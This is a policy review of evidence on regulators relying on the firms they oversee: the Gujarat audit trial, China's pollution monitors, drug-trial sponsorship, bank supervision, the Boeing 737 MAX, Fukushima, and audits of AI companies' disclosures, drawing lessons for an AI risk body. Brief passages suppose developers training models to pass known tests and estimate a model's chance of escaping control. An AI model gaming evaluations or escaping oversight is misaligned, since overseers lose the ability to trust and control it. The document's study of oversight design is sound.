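Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran the strongest of these studies with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, India, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required the state's dirtier plants to submit a yearly pollution audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could lose its licence for a false report and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

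The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
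| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of readings, unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, perhaps because a reading just under the limit attracts little attention and is easy to make up.

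The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, but auditors still reported more narrow passes than the colleges found. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more pollution when the central fund paid them. So the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining the scheme.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new system than at those in the comparison group. Most of the fall was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and they also faced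 the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 percent of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than half.

Researchers cannot tell which of the four changes produced the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them and the sample was too small to test them separately. The changes may also depend on each other. If the researchers had only raised the fee, auditors could have kept the extra money without doing better work. If they had added re-checks but let plants go on choosing their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still have won business. If they had assigned auditors randomly at the old fee, it would not have covered the cost of taking the readings.

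Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been drifting down, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, relative to the other plants, when the accuracy bonus began. This timing suggests the bonus mattered, although no randomly chosen group went without it. A government that adopted only the cheapest of the four changes would have no good reason to expect the 80 percent effect.

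Duflo and colleagues estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, the benefit at $7,300. They warn that the effect could fade after two years, for example if the re-checkers began colluding with the auditors.

### Taking the readings away from officials

Governments can bias their own information as well. In China, local officials' promotion depended partly on meeting pollution targets, and the same officials collected the readings and sent them to the central government. They could leave out the dirtiest hours or write down a lower number. In 2012 the central government began connecting monitoring stations to a system that sent every reading to it and to the public in real time.

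*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared readings of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. The equipment and measurement method stayed the same, but reported levels immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre. That rise was 35 percent of the average level after the switch, and a larger percentage of the lower levels officials had reported before it. Satellite measurements of haze did not jump, so the air had not suddenly got worse. *Replication* (Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney, 2024) reproduced the results and found that they remained when the weather data were handled in other ways.

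The researchers could estimate the jump separately for 74 cities, and it was clearly positive in 33 of them. Under-reporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities, but a city's rate of corruption convictions did not reliably predict it. Officials seem to have mainly under-reported the pollutant that usually decided their city's score, since after the switch reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 percent and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. This pattern looks more like ordinary officials responding to a target than like a few corrupt ones.

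*Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used satellite data to study how local governments responded to better pollution readings. The governments cleaned up around the monitors, where pollution fell by 3.2 percent compared with areas farther away. The effect on pollution across whole cities was small and could have been due to chance, according to a summary of the study by HKUST (2025), a university in Hong Kong.

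### Who pays for the study

Drug companies pay for most drug trials, so medicine has the largest body of evidence on how sponsors affect results. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) pooled 75 papers for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research. The papers compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Only four papers covered harms, too few to show a difference either way.

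Standard checks on research quality did not detect the bias. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on randomisation and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment). A risk body that checked only whether a developer's safety tests followed good practice could miss the same kind of bias.

The pattern continued in the most-cited company-sponsored trials of 2019 to 2022. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92 percent of the trials with only industry funding and 80 percent of those with mixed funding, according to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*.

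None of this proves that the money changes the result, because companies might just be good at choosing which drugs to test. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials that Wyeth alone paid for, but in only one of the three that had other funding. Across 509 published trials, a drug's measured advantage over the alternatives was 49 percent larger when its own maker sponsored the trial.

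Oostrom found little sign that sponsors had rigged the trials through the dose, length or choice of patients, though they may have done so in ways the data do not record. Much of the effect seems to come from unpublished trials. Company trials were more likely to be published if the company's drug did well, and this link was much weaker for other trials. Oostrom estimates that unpublished trials could account for between half and nine-tenths of the effect, depending on how many are missing.

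In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials whose investigators had not registered them before enrolling patients. The sponsorship effect then shrank, but other medical publishing practices were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decrease.

Oostrom's figures also bear on whether a risk body could rely on rival companies to correct each other. The sponsorship effect was 39 percent in drug pairs that had at least one trial without company backing. It was 83 percent in comparisons that used only industry-funded trials, presumably because rival companies bias the results in opposite directions. A risk body that heard from two rival developers might therefore get two exaggerated accounts, and the truth need not lie halfway between them.

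The evidence is weaker for people who summarise other people's research, as many advisers to a risk body would. Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (*Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, 2019) could not tell whether reviewers' financial ties were associated with the results of their reviews. They still advise readers to prefer reviews by people without such ties.

### Two supervisors for the same bank

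Many American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, and the two take turns to examine the bank at intervals fixed by law. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare how different officials apply identical rules to the same bank. Their data covered state-chartered banks with assets below $10 billion from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

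Federal supervisors downgraded a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors then undid some of this by upgrading more often. Banks also reported worse loans and more capital under federal examiners. Banks were more likely to fail where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones. This correlation does not prove that leniency caused the failures, but it counts against the idea that federal examiners were simply too harsh.

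In the April 2013 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues attributed the gap between state and federal supervisors to concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for corruption as an explanation. They counted as corruption the "revolving door" of jobs between regulator and industry, which might lead state officials to go easy on banks that could later hire them. In the January 2012 version, they had written that capture by the industry and the characteristics of supervisory staff could explain some of the differences between states.

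One study of banks suggests that a supervisor can be too lenient even when no official benefits, though it cannot rule out the revolving door elsewhere. A state examiner who worries that a downgrade will hurt local lending is in much the same position as an AI official whose minister wants a data centre. Banning the official from taking an industry job would not remove that worry. More staff might help if a staff shortage is part of the cause, and so might moving the risk body to a department that isn't responsible for investment.

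### Declaring a conflict

A declaration of interests is the cheapest and most common safeguard. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every conflict-of-interest policy includes disclosure, however much the policies otherwise differ.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested the disclosure of conflicts of interest in the laboratory. Volunteers estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to compensate.

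Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Some advisers feel that disclosing their interest gives them moral permission to pursue it. Others expect the listener to discount their advice, so they exaggerate more to compensate. Suppose a jar holds $20 and an adviser with an undeclared interest would have said $24. After declaring the interest, she expects to be discounted and says $30. The listener takes off $3 and settles on $27, which is further from the truth than her original $24. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found evidence for both motives in further experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. They still thought transparency desirable, provided that nobody treats it as a substitute for removing the conflict.

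Later experiments give mixed evidence on how far this applies outside the laboratory. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduced the harm in some of them. They object that experiments in which disclosure works well often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is not a neutral judge, having helped run the original experiments, but the objection is fair. A developer's safety staff may sincerely but mistakenly believe that their model is fine, and declaring that they work for the developer would not help anyone find the mistake.

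Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers reputations to protect, again using jars of coins. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition might keep a risk body's consultants honest, since the body can choose among them, but it has no such choice of sources for what happened inside one company's training run.

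### Which results should carry over to AI

The re-checks in Gujarat worked because two people who sample the same pipe with the same equipment should get about the same number. Some AI tests can be repeated in a similar way. A risk body could fix a list of 500 dangerous requests and a scoring rule, have one evaluator run them on a particular version of a model, and have another repeat the test on a random fifth of the requests. Small differences would be normal, but a large and persistent one would need explaining. All the Gujarat measures should work fairly well for these tests, as long as the re-checker has access to the same version of the model.

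Many AI risks have no agreed measure. Two honest and competent teams might put the chance that a model could escape its developer's control at 1 percent and 20 percent. A gap between evaluator and re-checker would then not be evidence of bias, and a bonus for accuracy would reward evaluators for guessing the re-checker's answer. Random assignment and central payment avoid this problem because they remove the evaluator's reason to please the developer, whether or not anyone can score the answer. They are therefore worth adopting even though their effect would be hard to show.

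The AI market is also much smaller. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers and few teams able to test their models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs a lot of time to learn the client's business. That would suit embedded evaluators, who might serve for two or three years, with someone other than the developer choosing and paying them.

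More truthful reports may not make developers more careful if the risk body can only advise. In Gujarat, the plants that cut their pollution were the ones facing serious penalties.

China's monitors are a good model for anything a computer can log, such as how many training runs a company starts or how often a safety filter is triggered. An automatic feed would stop the company from choosing which days to report. But Chinese cities cleaned the air around the monitors, and developers could likewise train a model to do well on the tests they know about without changing its other behaviour. Changing the tests often and keeping some of them secret would help. Tampering with the feed would also be harder to detect than in China, because private training runs have no independent measurement like the satellite's.

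Registration of tests probably transfers most easily to AI. It would give the body the fixed list of tests that disclosure theory recommends, before anyone knows the results, and it requires no agreement about what counts as dangerous. Developers test their models too often to register every experiment, so a rule would have to cover only the formal tests on which a release decision depends. The evidence that registration reduced bias in medicine is only suggestive.

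Bank ratings are in one way the closest match to AI risk, because a rating is partly a matter of judgement. Rotating supervisors exposed a difference between them without anyone having to know the right rating for each bank. Two public bodies that answer to different ministers could likewise take turns examining the same AI models. A persistent gap between their findings would at least show that one was too soft or the other too harsh. In banking, later failures helped to show which. AI failures may be too few to settle the question, and some of the failures that people worry about would be too serious to learn from afterwards.

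The coin-jar experiments are the weakest guide because they involved small stakes and simple guesses, while a developer and a risk body deal with each other for years and the body can sometimes check what it is told. The experiments give good reason to stay cautious after an adviser declares an interest, but little reason to stop asking for declarations.

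## Inquiries into regulators that relied on the firms they oversaw

Official inquiries can show how a distorted report gets past a regulator, because they obtain internal emails and question the people who wrote them. Experiments seldom show this, though they can measure how much a source with a stake in the outcome distorts its reports. The three cases below involve an aircraft maker, a nuclear power company and the largest Wall Street banks. In each case, the regulator had legal powers that Britain's AI Security Institute lacks, but it still missed a serious risk or failed to act on it.

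### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of every new American airliner. It doesn't have enough engineers to check each part, so for more than 50 years it has authorised people in the industry to do much of the checking on its behalf. Under the older arrangement, the FAA appointed these people individually, and each dealt regularly with an FAA contact. A programme that took full effect in 2009 let Boeing choose and manage the employees who did this work. About 1,500 Boeing employees were acting for the FAA while the company developed the 737 MAX airliner. Boeing paid them, and they dealt with the FAA's engineers through Boeing managers.

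The FAA could see little of Boeing's work on the 737 MAX for itself. After an 18-month investigation, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that the office overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, for all of the company's airliners. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, including safety documents it had originally kept.

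Some of those documents concerned new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS used only one sensor at a time. On one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly and the plane crashed. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. The committee's records show what Boeing staff knew about MCAS and how much of that they passed on.

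| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic" | Nothing |
| June 2013 | Staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training | The description they had chosen |
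| December 2015 | An employee acting for the FAA asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS | Nothing |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful MCAS that also worked at low speed | FAA test pilots learned of it; the offices responsible for overseeing Boeing and for pilot training did not |
| Hours later | Boeing asked to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual | The request, which the FAA approved |
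| June 2016 | An employee acting for the FAA asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly | Nothing |

Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, so the ten-second result should have cast doubt on the whole design. Four of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the result, but no rule required them to tell the agency, and the committee found no evidence that any of them did. The FAA did not know there was a result to ask for, which is the weakness Dye found in voluntary disclosure.

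Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. Its lawyers told the committee that employees had repeatedly described the system to the FAA by name and had called it new. That may well be true, but the FAA could still have misunderstood the system, because the information went in pieces to offices that did not share it. When Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the manual, it said that the system activated only far outside normal flight. The officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had been redesigned. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

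*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a later audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that the FAA and Boeing had both followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An AI risk body could have the same problem. A developer might send every document on an agreed list, and the body might still not learn that a model it approved in March was given a new tool in April.

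Several groups could have objected. The Boeing employees acting for the FAA raised concerns with Boeing colleagues rather than the FAA, and those colleagues explained them away. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39 percent of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Unions representing the FAA's own engineers warned in February 2017, a month before the agency certified the MAX, that later spot checks were unlikely to find unsafe features. The engineers also had reason to doubt their managers would back them, since managers had overruled specialists in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for another airliner. Airline pilots had the strongest interest in objecting, but most did not know MCAS existed.

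Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the crew, which includes MCAS. The FAA must approve each engineer a manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf, and it can't delegate decisions on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. The act also makes it an offence for a company's managers to interfere with employees acting for the FAA.

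These changes deal with most of the failures in the table, but the employees still work for Boeing. The Department of Transportation OIG concluded in early 2021 that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that these employees were independent enough, and its auditors wrote that "much work remains" (quoted in Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight*). In 2024 an expert panel created by the act found that a reorganisation at Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, particularly in decisions on pay and layoffs.

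A whistleblower inquiry by the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests that the FAA was running to decide whether the MAX could fly again. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, as the ten-second result from 2012 had.

### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the plant. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Japan's parliament appointed an independent ten-member commission, which held 900 hours of hearings. The commission concluded in 2012 that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO amounted to regulatory capture, according to Nuclear Engineering International's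 *A manmade accident*.

The commission traced the capture largely to a gap in expertise. Many NISA officials were generalists posted there for a few years, while TEPCO's engineers spent their careers on reactors. NISA officials could read a safety calculation but had difficulty judging whether its assumptions were reasonable. The commission also called the regulators' independence from the ministry and the power companies "a mockery".

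In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami at the site could reach 15.7 metres, while the plant's defences assumed a height of about 6 metres. The company treated the figure as provisional and asked a civil engineering society to study the method. It did not give NISA the estimate until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

That delay was only part of the problem. The commission found that NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing to prevent this, but gave no specific instruction. Years earlier, another public body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had told power companies that they need not plan for a long blackout, and then asked the companies to write the justification. Better disclosure would not cure this kind of information capture, because officials had the facts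 but had come to share the industry's view of which facts mattered.

Outsiders did raise concerns with regulators. In 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura told one of NISA's own expert panels that TEPCO had ignored a huge tsunami that struck the same coast in 869. NISA left the matter for a later stage of the review. In 2000 a former contractor at the plant had written to the authorities about falsified inspection records. Regulators took two years to make the case public and passed his name to TEPCO. This probably discouraged others from reporting problems.

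Japan replaced NISA in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is led by five commissioners and separate from the economy ministry. After a transition period, most of its staff may not move back to ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority absorbed a technical support organisation in 2014 to gain expertise. Since 2020, its inspectors have been allowed to go anywhere in a plant at any time.

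The new authority has shown that it can refuse a company. In November 2024 it rejected an application to restart a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, the first such refusal since the disaster. But the evidence about the fault came from the company's own drilling, and in 2020 the authority found that the company had rewritten some of the drilling records. Moving the regulator out of the ministry reduced the pressure to approve applications, but the regulator still depended on the company for rock samples. An AI risk body made independent in the same way would still depend on companies for training logs.

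### The New York Fed's resident examiners

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks. Before 2008 its teams of examiners worked inside these banks, where they had desks, attended meetings and could ask for almost any document. They still failed to see how exposed the banks were to the coming crisis, which Bernanke's *Financial Regulation and Supervision after the Crisis* (2009) called the most severe financial crisis since the Great Depression. In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the examiners had missed this and gave him unlimited access, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

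The examiners could not see for themselves the overall risk in thousands of complicated positions, so they judged it largely from the banks' own models and management's account of the positions. They had the right to demand more information, but they needed bankers to answer promptly and explain the documents, so they had a reason to stay on good terms with them.

Beim's report described examiners who deferred to the banks and were slow to press them on problems. One interviewee told him, "within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in". Beim blamed much of this on the New York Fed's own culture. Staff were afraid to contradict their bosses, and the examiners, who were best placed to object, had learned that objecting did them no good. Managers also weakened individual findings by turning them into a consensus.

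Beim recommended hiring experts who would speak up, and encouraging them to do so. The New York Fed hired specialists, and in 2011 it placed one of them, the lawyer Carmen Segarra, at Goldman Sachs. Segarra concluded that the bank had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors pressed her to change the finding, and the New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. In 2014 journalists published recordings she had secretly made at work. The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed her for her findings, and a court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds. One disputed dismissal can't settle whether the culture had changed, but the recordings capture supervisors discussing how hard to push the bank, which is what Beim had worried about.

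Other changes relied less on the courage of individual examiners. Since 2009 the Federal Reserve has run stress tests, in which it estimates each large bank's losses in a hypothetical severe recession. It later began using its own models, although the banks still supply the data. A committee drawn from across the Federal Reserve now oversees the supervision of the largest banks, so the examiners stationed at a bank are no longer the only people with an informed view of it. But when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors in San Francisco had identified many of the bank's weaknesses and had not acted forcefully enough.

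This case is the closest of the three to an embedded evaluator, and Anthropic itself has compared the outside evaluators it hosts to resident bank examiners. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because examiners grew deferential even with public salaries and legal authority. Evaluators whose access depends on the company's consent have more to lose by offending it. They will also eat with the safety team, hear its explanations every day and probably come to like its members. Statistical studies of bank supervisors likewise found leniency but not corruption.

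The remedy is to let evaluators report findings without first passing them through people who want to avoid conflict. For instance, each evaluator could send findings and any dissent directly to the risk body, which would keep the original wording alongside the agreed report. A second team that has never met the developer's staff could use the same logs to check the conclusions.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets firmer terms of access. It keeps resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant, limits how long they stay at one site, and requires the company to give them immediate access. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. An AI company could adopt a similar rule against staff telling colleagues which internal channels and test runs an evaluator is looking at.

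### The case for delegation

Regulators mostly delegate for practical reasons. The people who understand a new aircraft best are usually the people who designed it, and a government that tried to hire enough of them would have to match the industry's pay and would leave manufacturers short of engineers. Waiting for official checks also costs money and delays safer designs along with dangerous ones. The FAA said it aimed to leave well-understood, low-risk work to the manufacturers so that its own specialists could concentrate on whatever was new or critical.

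Going by the safety record, the FAA's delegation of certification work to manufacturers went well for a long time. US commercial aviation deaths per passenger carried fell by 95 percent in the two decades before the first MAX crash. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, on more than ten million flights a year. Delegated staff had approved a large share of the aircraft designs used on those flights, and in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft. The Department of Transportation OIG, though critical over the MAX, described the FAA's historical safety record as excellent.

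The older system of individual appointments is the strongest candidate for a form of dependence that worked. An engineer who had served under both systems told the Seattle Times that under the old one "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if engineers did not decide as the FAA would. Boeing paid their wages, but the FAA controlled the appointments that made them valuable. The 2020 act restores part of that control by giving the FAA a say over each engineer.

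However, the safety record can't prove that the older system was better. Pilot training, air traffic control and engines all improved over the same decades, and some of the safest years came after 2009, under the programme that failed on the MAX. Mistakes in aviation also tend to come to light, because planes make millions of flights and a separate agency investigates every serious accident. A risk body that delegated AI safety testing would have far fewer events to learn from.

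An AI risk body could delegate part of its work. A developer's staff could rerun a standard set of tests on each minor update, with the body repeating a sample, while the body itself examined new abilities and new safeguards. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how such a division can fail. Boeing staff had a reason to describe the MCAS flight-control software as a small addition to a familiar system, and the FAA relied partly on that description when deciding what to examine closely. The risk body therefore has to decide for itself what counts as routine, using criteria that don't depend on how the developer describes a change. For example, a rule that the body must examine "any system that can act without a person's approval" would be harder to get around than one covering "any significant new feature".

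In September 2025 the FAA allowed Boeing to resume the final safety sign-off on some new planes in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors doing it in the others. If the inspectors consistently find more faults in their weeks than Boeing finds in its own, the FAA can use the difference to measure how many faults are missed when it delegates the work.

### How much weight inquiries can bear

Inquiries follow failures, which can make dependence look more dangerous than it is. Suppose that 90 out of 100 regulators depend heavily on the firms they oversee, and that one in ten of these regulators, and one in ten of the rest, suffers a disaster. Nine of the ten resulting inquiries would find a regulator that depended on its firms, even though dependence had not affected the chance of a disaster.

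A good inquiry can partly establish whether missing information mattered by following the facts of the particular case. An international team that reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX's certification believed that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, the agency would probably have demanded a special study, which would probably have found the danger. This is evidence that missing information mattered, but the team made its judgement knowing that two of the planes had crashed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure collected about 600,000 pages of records, including an engineer's question about a faulty sensor. The question stands out because of the crashes, but in 2015 it may have looked like dozens of others that had harmless answers.

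Investigators have interests too. Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the House report. Beim was working for the head of the institution he criticised, though this makes his harsh conclusions easier to believe. Inquiries may also depend on the bodies they investigate. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes.

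It helps to have several investigations of the same event with different sponsors. The House committee, the inspector general and the international team all found that the FAA had an incomplete picture of MCAS, although they differed in how harshly they judged Boeing. In Japan, the government ran an inquiry alongside parliament's and published the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012). A private foundation organised a third inquiry, and a decade later a new commission revisited the lessons in Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022).

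More inquiries into disasters would not show how often regulators rely on firms without harm resulting, because that requires examining cases that ended well. An AI risk body could pick ten released models at random, including some that had caused no trouble, and compare what each developer had reported with its internal records. The body could trust developers somewhat more than these three cases suggest if eight of the ten reports were complete, but if only three were, it would have found the problem without waiting for a disaster.

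## Audits of what AI companies disclose

No published audit appears to have compared a sample of AI developers' safety reports with the companies' internal records. Outside researchers can't see those records, so they list what a company ought to disclose, or has promised to, and count how many of those items appear in its published documents.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Academics at Stanford and other universities have run the best-known of these audits since 2023. It covers foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safety tests, and 36 concern its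 distribution and use.

The average score was just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Most companies publish some results from tests of abilities and risks, but often don't describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

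The average has gone up and then down, but the researchers also changed how they collected and scored the information.

| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public documents that the researchers gathered | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies submitted, on the same 100 indicators | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven company reports and six that the researchers wrote, on a new set of indicators | 41 |

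Much of the rise in 2024 happened because researchers asked companies for information. Companies that filled in the researchers' form published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This is encouraging for a risk body without legal powers, because the researchers used a fixed list of questions and a public score to get answers that companies had not previously volunteered.

The fall in scores in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter. It also added companies with low scores, but they can't explain the whole fall, because Google lost 6 points, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The stricter indicators may explain some of these losses. Effort matters too, since companies that write their own reports score considerably higher. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency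 of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Anthropic and Mistral among the six that did not. The clearest evidence of companies disclosing less comes from AI21 Labs, which published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies can respond to the index before it comes out. In 2023 the researchers sent each company its scores to rebut, and in later editions they discussed disclosures with company staff. The researchers also have a possible conflict of interest, because Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. The team says it had finalized all the scores by then and that a colleague reviewed his contributions. That seems a reasonable precaution, but few people can do this work, and the companies they score are obvious employers for them.

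### Promises to the White House

The index measures companies against the researchers' idea of openness. Researchers can also measure companies against promises the companies made themselves. In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

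Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent and settled the others with the rest of the team. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and Wang and colleagues blame much of it on vague promises. Two careful people could easily disagree, for example, about whether a company had done enough to "advance privacy".

Companies met 53 percent of the indicators on average, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. Despite its high score, OpenAI missed the indicator for reporting its model's limitations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

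Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds, so the average could not have been above 21 percent. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only the lower figure can be right. Companies scored best, at 92 percent, on marking AI-generated images and sound, but many earned those points because they made no such products.

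A company could fairly object that it had promised to do these things, not to publish proof. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company that scored zero may have kept its promise without publishing evidence. Wang and colleagues accept this, but argue that companies that make prominent public promises should show how they have kept them. In 2024, MIT Technology Review had asked the seven original signatories what they had done. Six replied, and their answers gave a broadly similar picture, with more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information.

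The commitments remained after a later administration rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, but nobody had set up a way to monitor them. In 2025, California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish frameworks, their own rules for managing severe risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that under this law the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives public bodies some power to check. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar approaches.

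### Audits since the new laws

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published comparable scores for companies' SB 53 frameworks or for the documents they produce under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU code scored slightly higher than others, mostly because they published more on topics such as usage policies. Those companies may already have been more open before they signed.

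Future auditors could easily check whether each framework contains the required headings, but they would find it harder to judge whether a company had set its danger threshold at a sensible level. Two companies could get full marks for publishing a threshold even if one had set it so high that no model would ever reach it.

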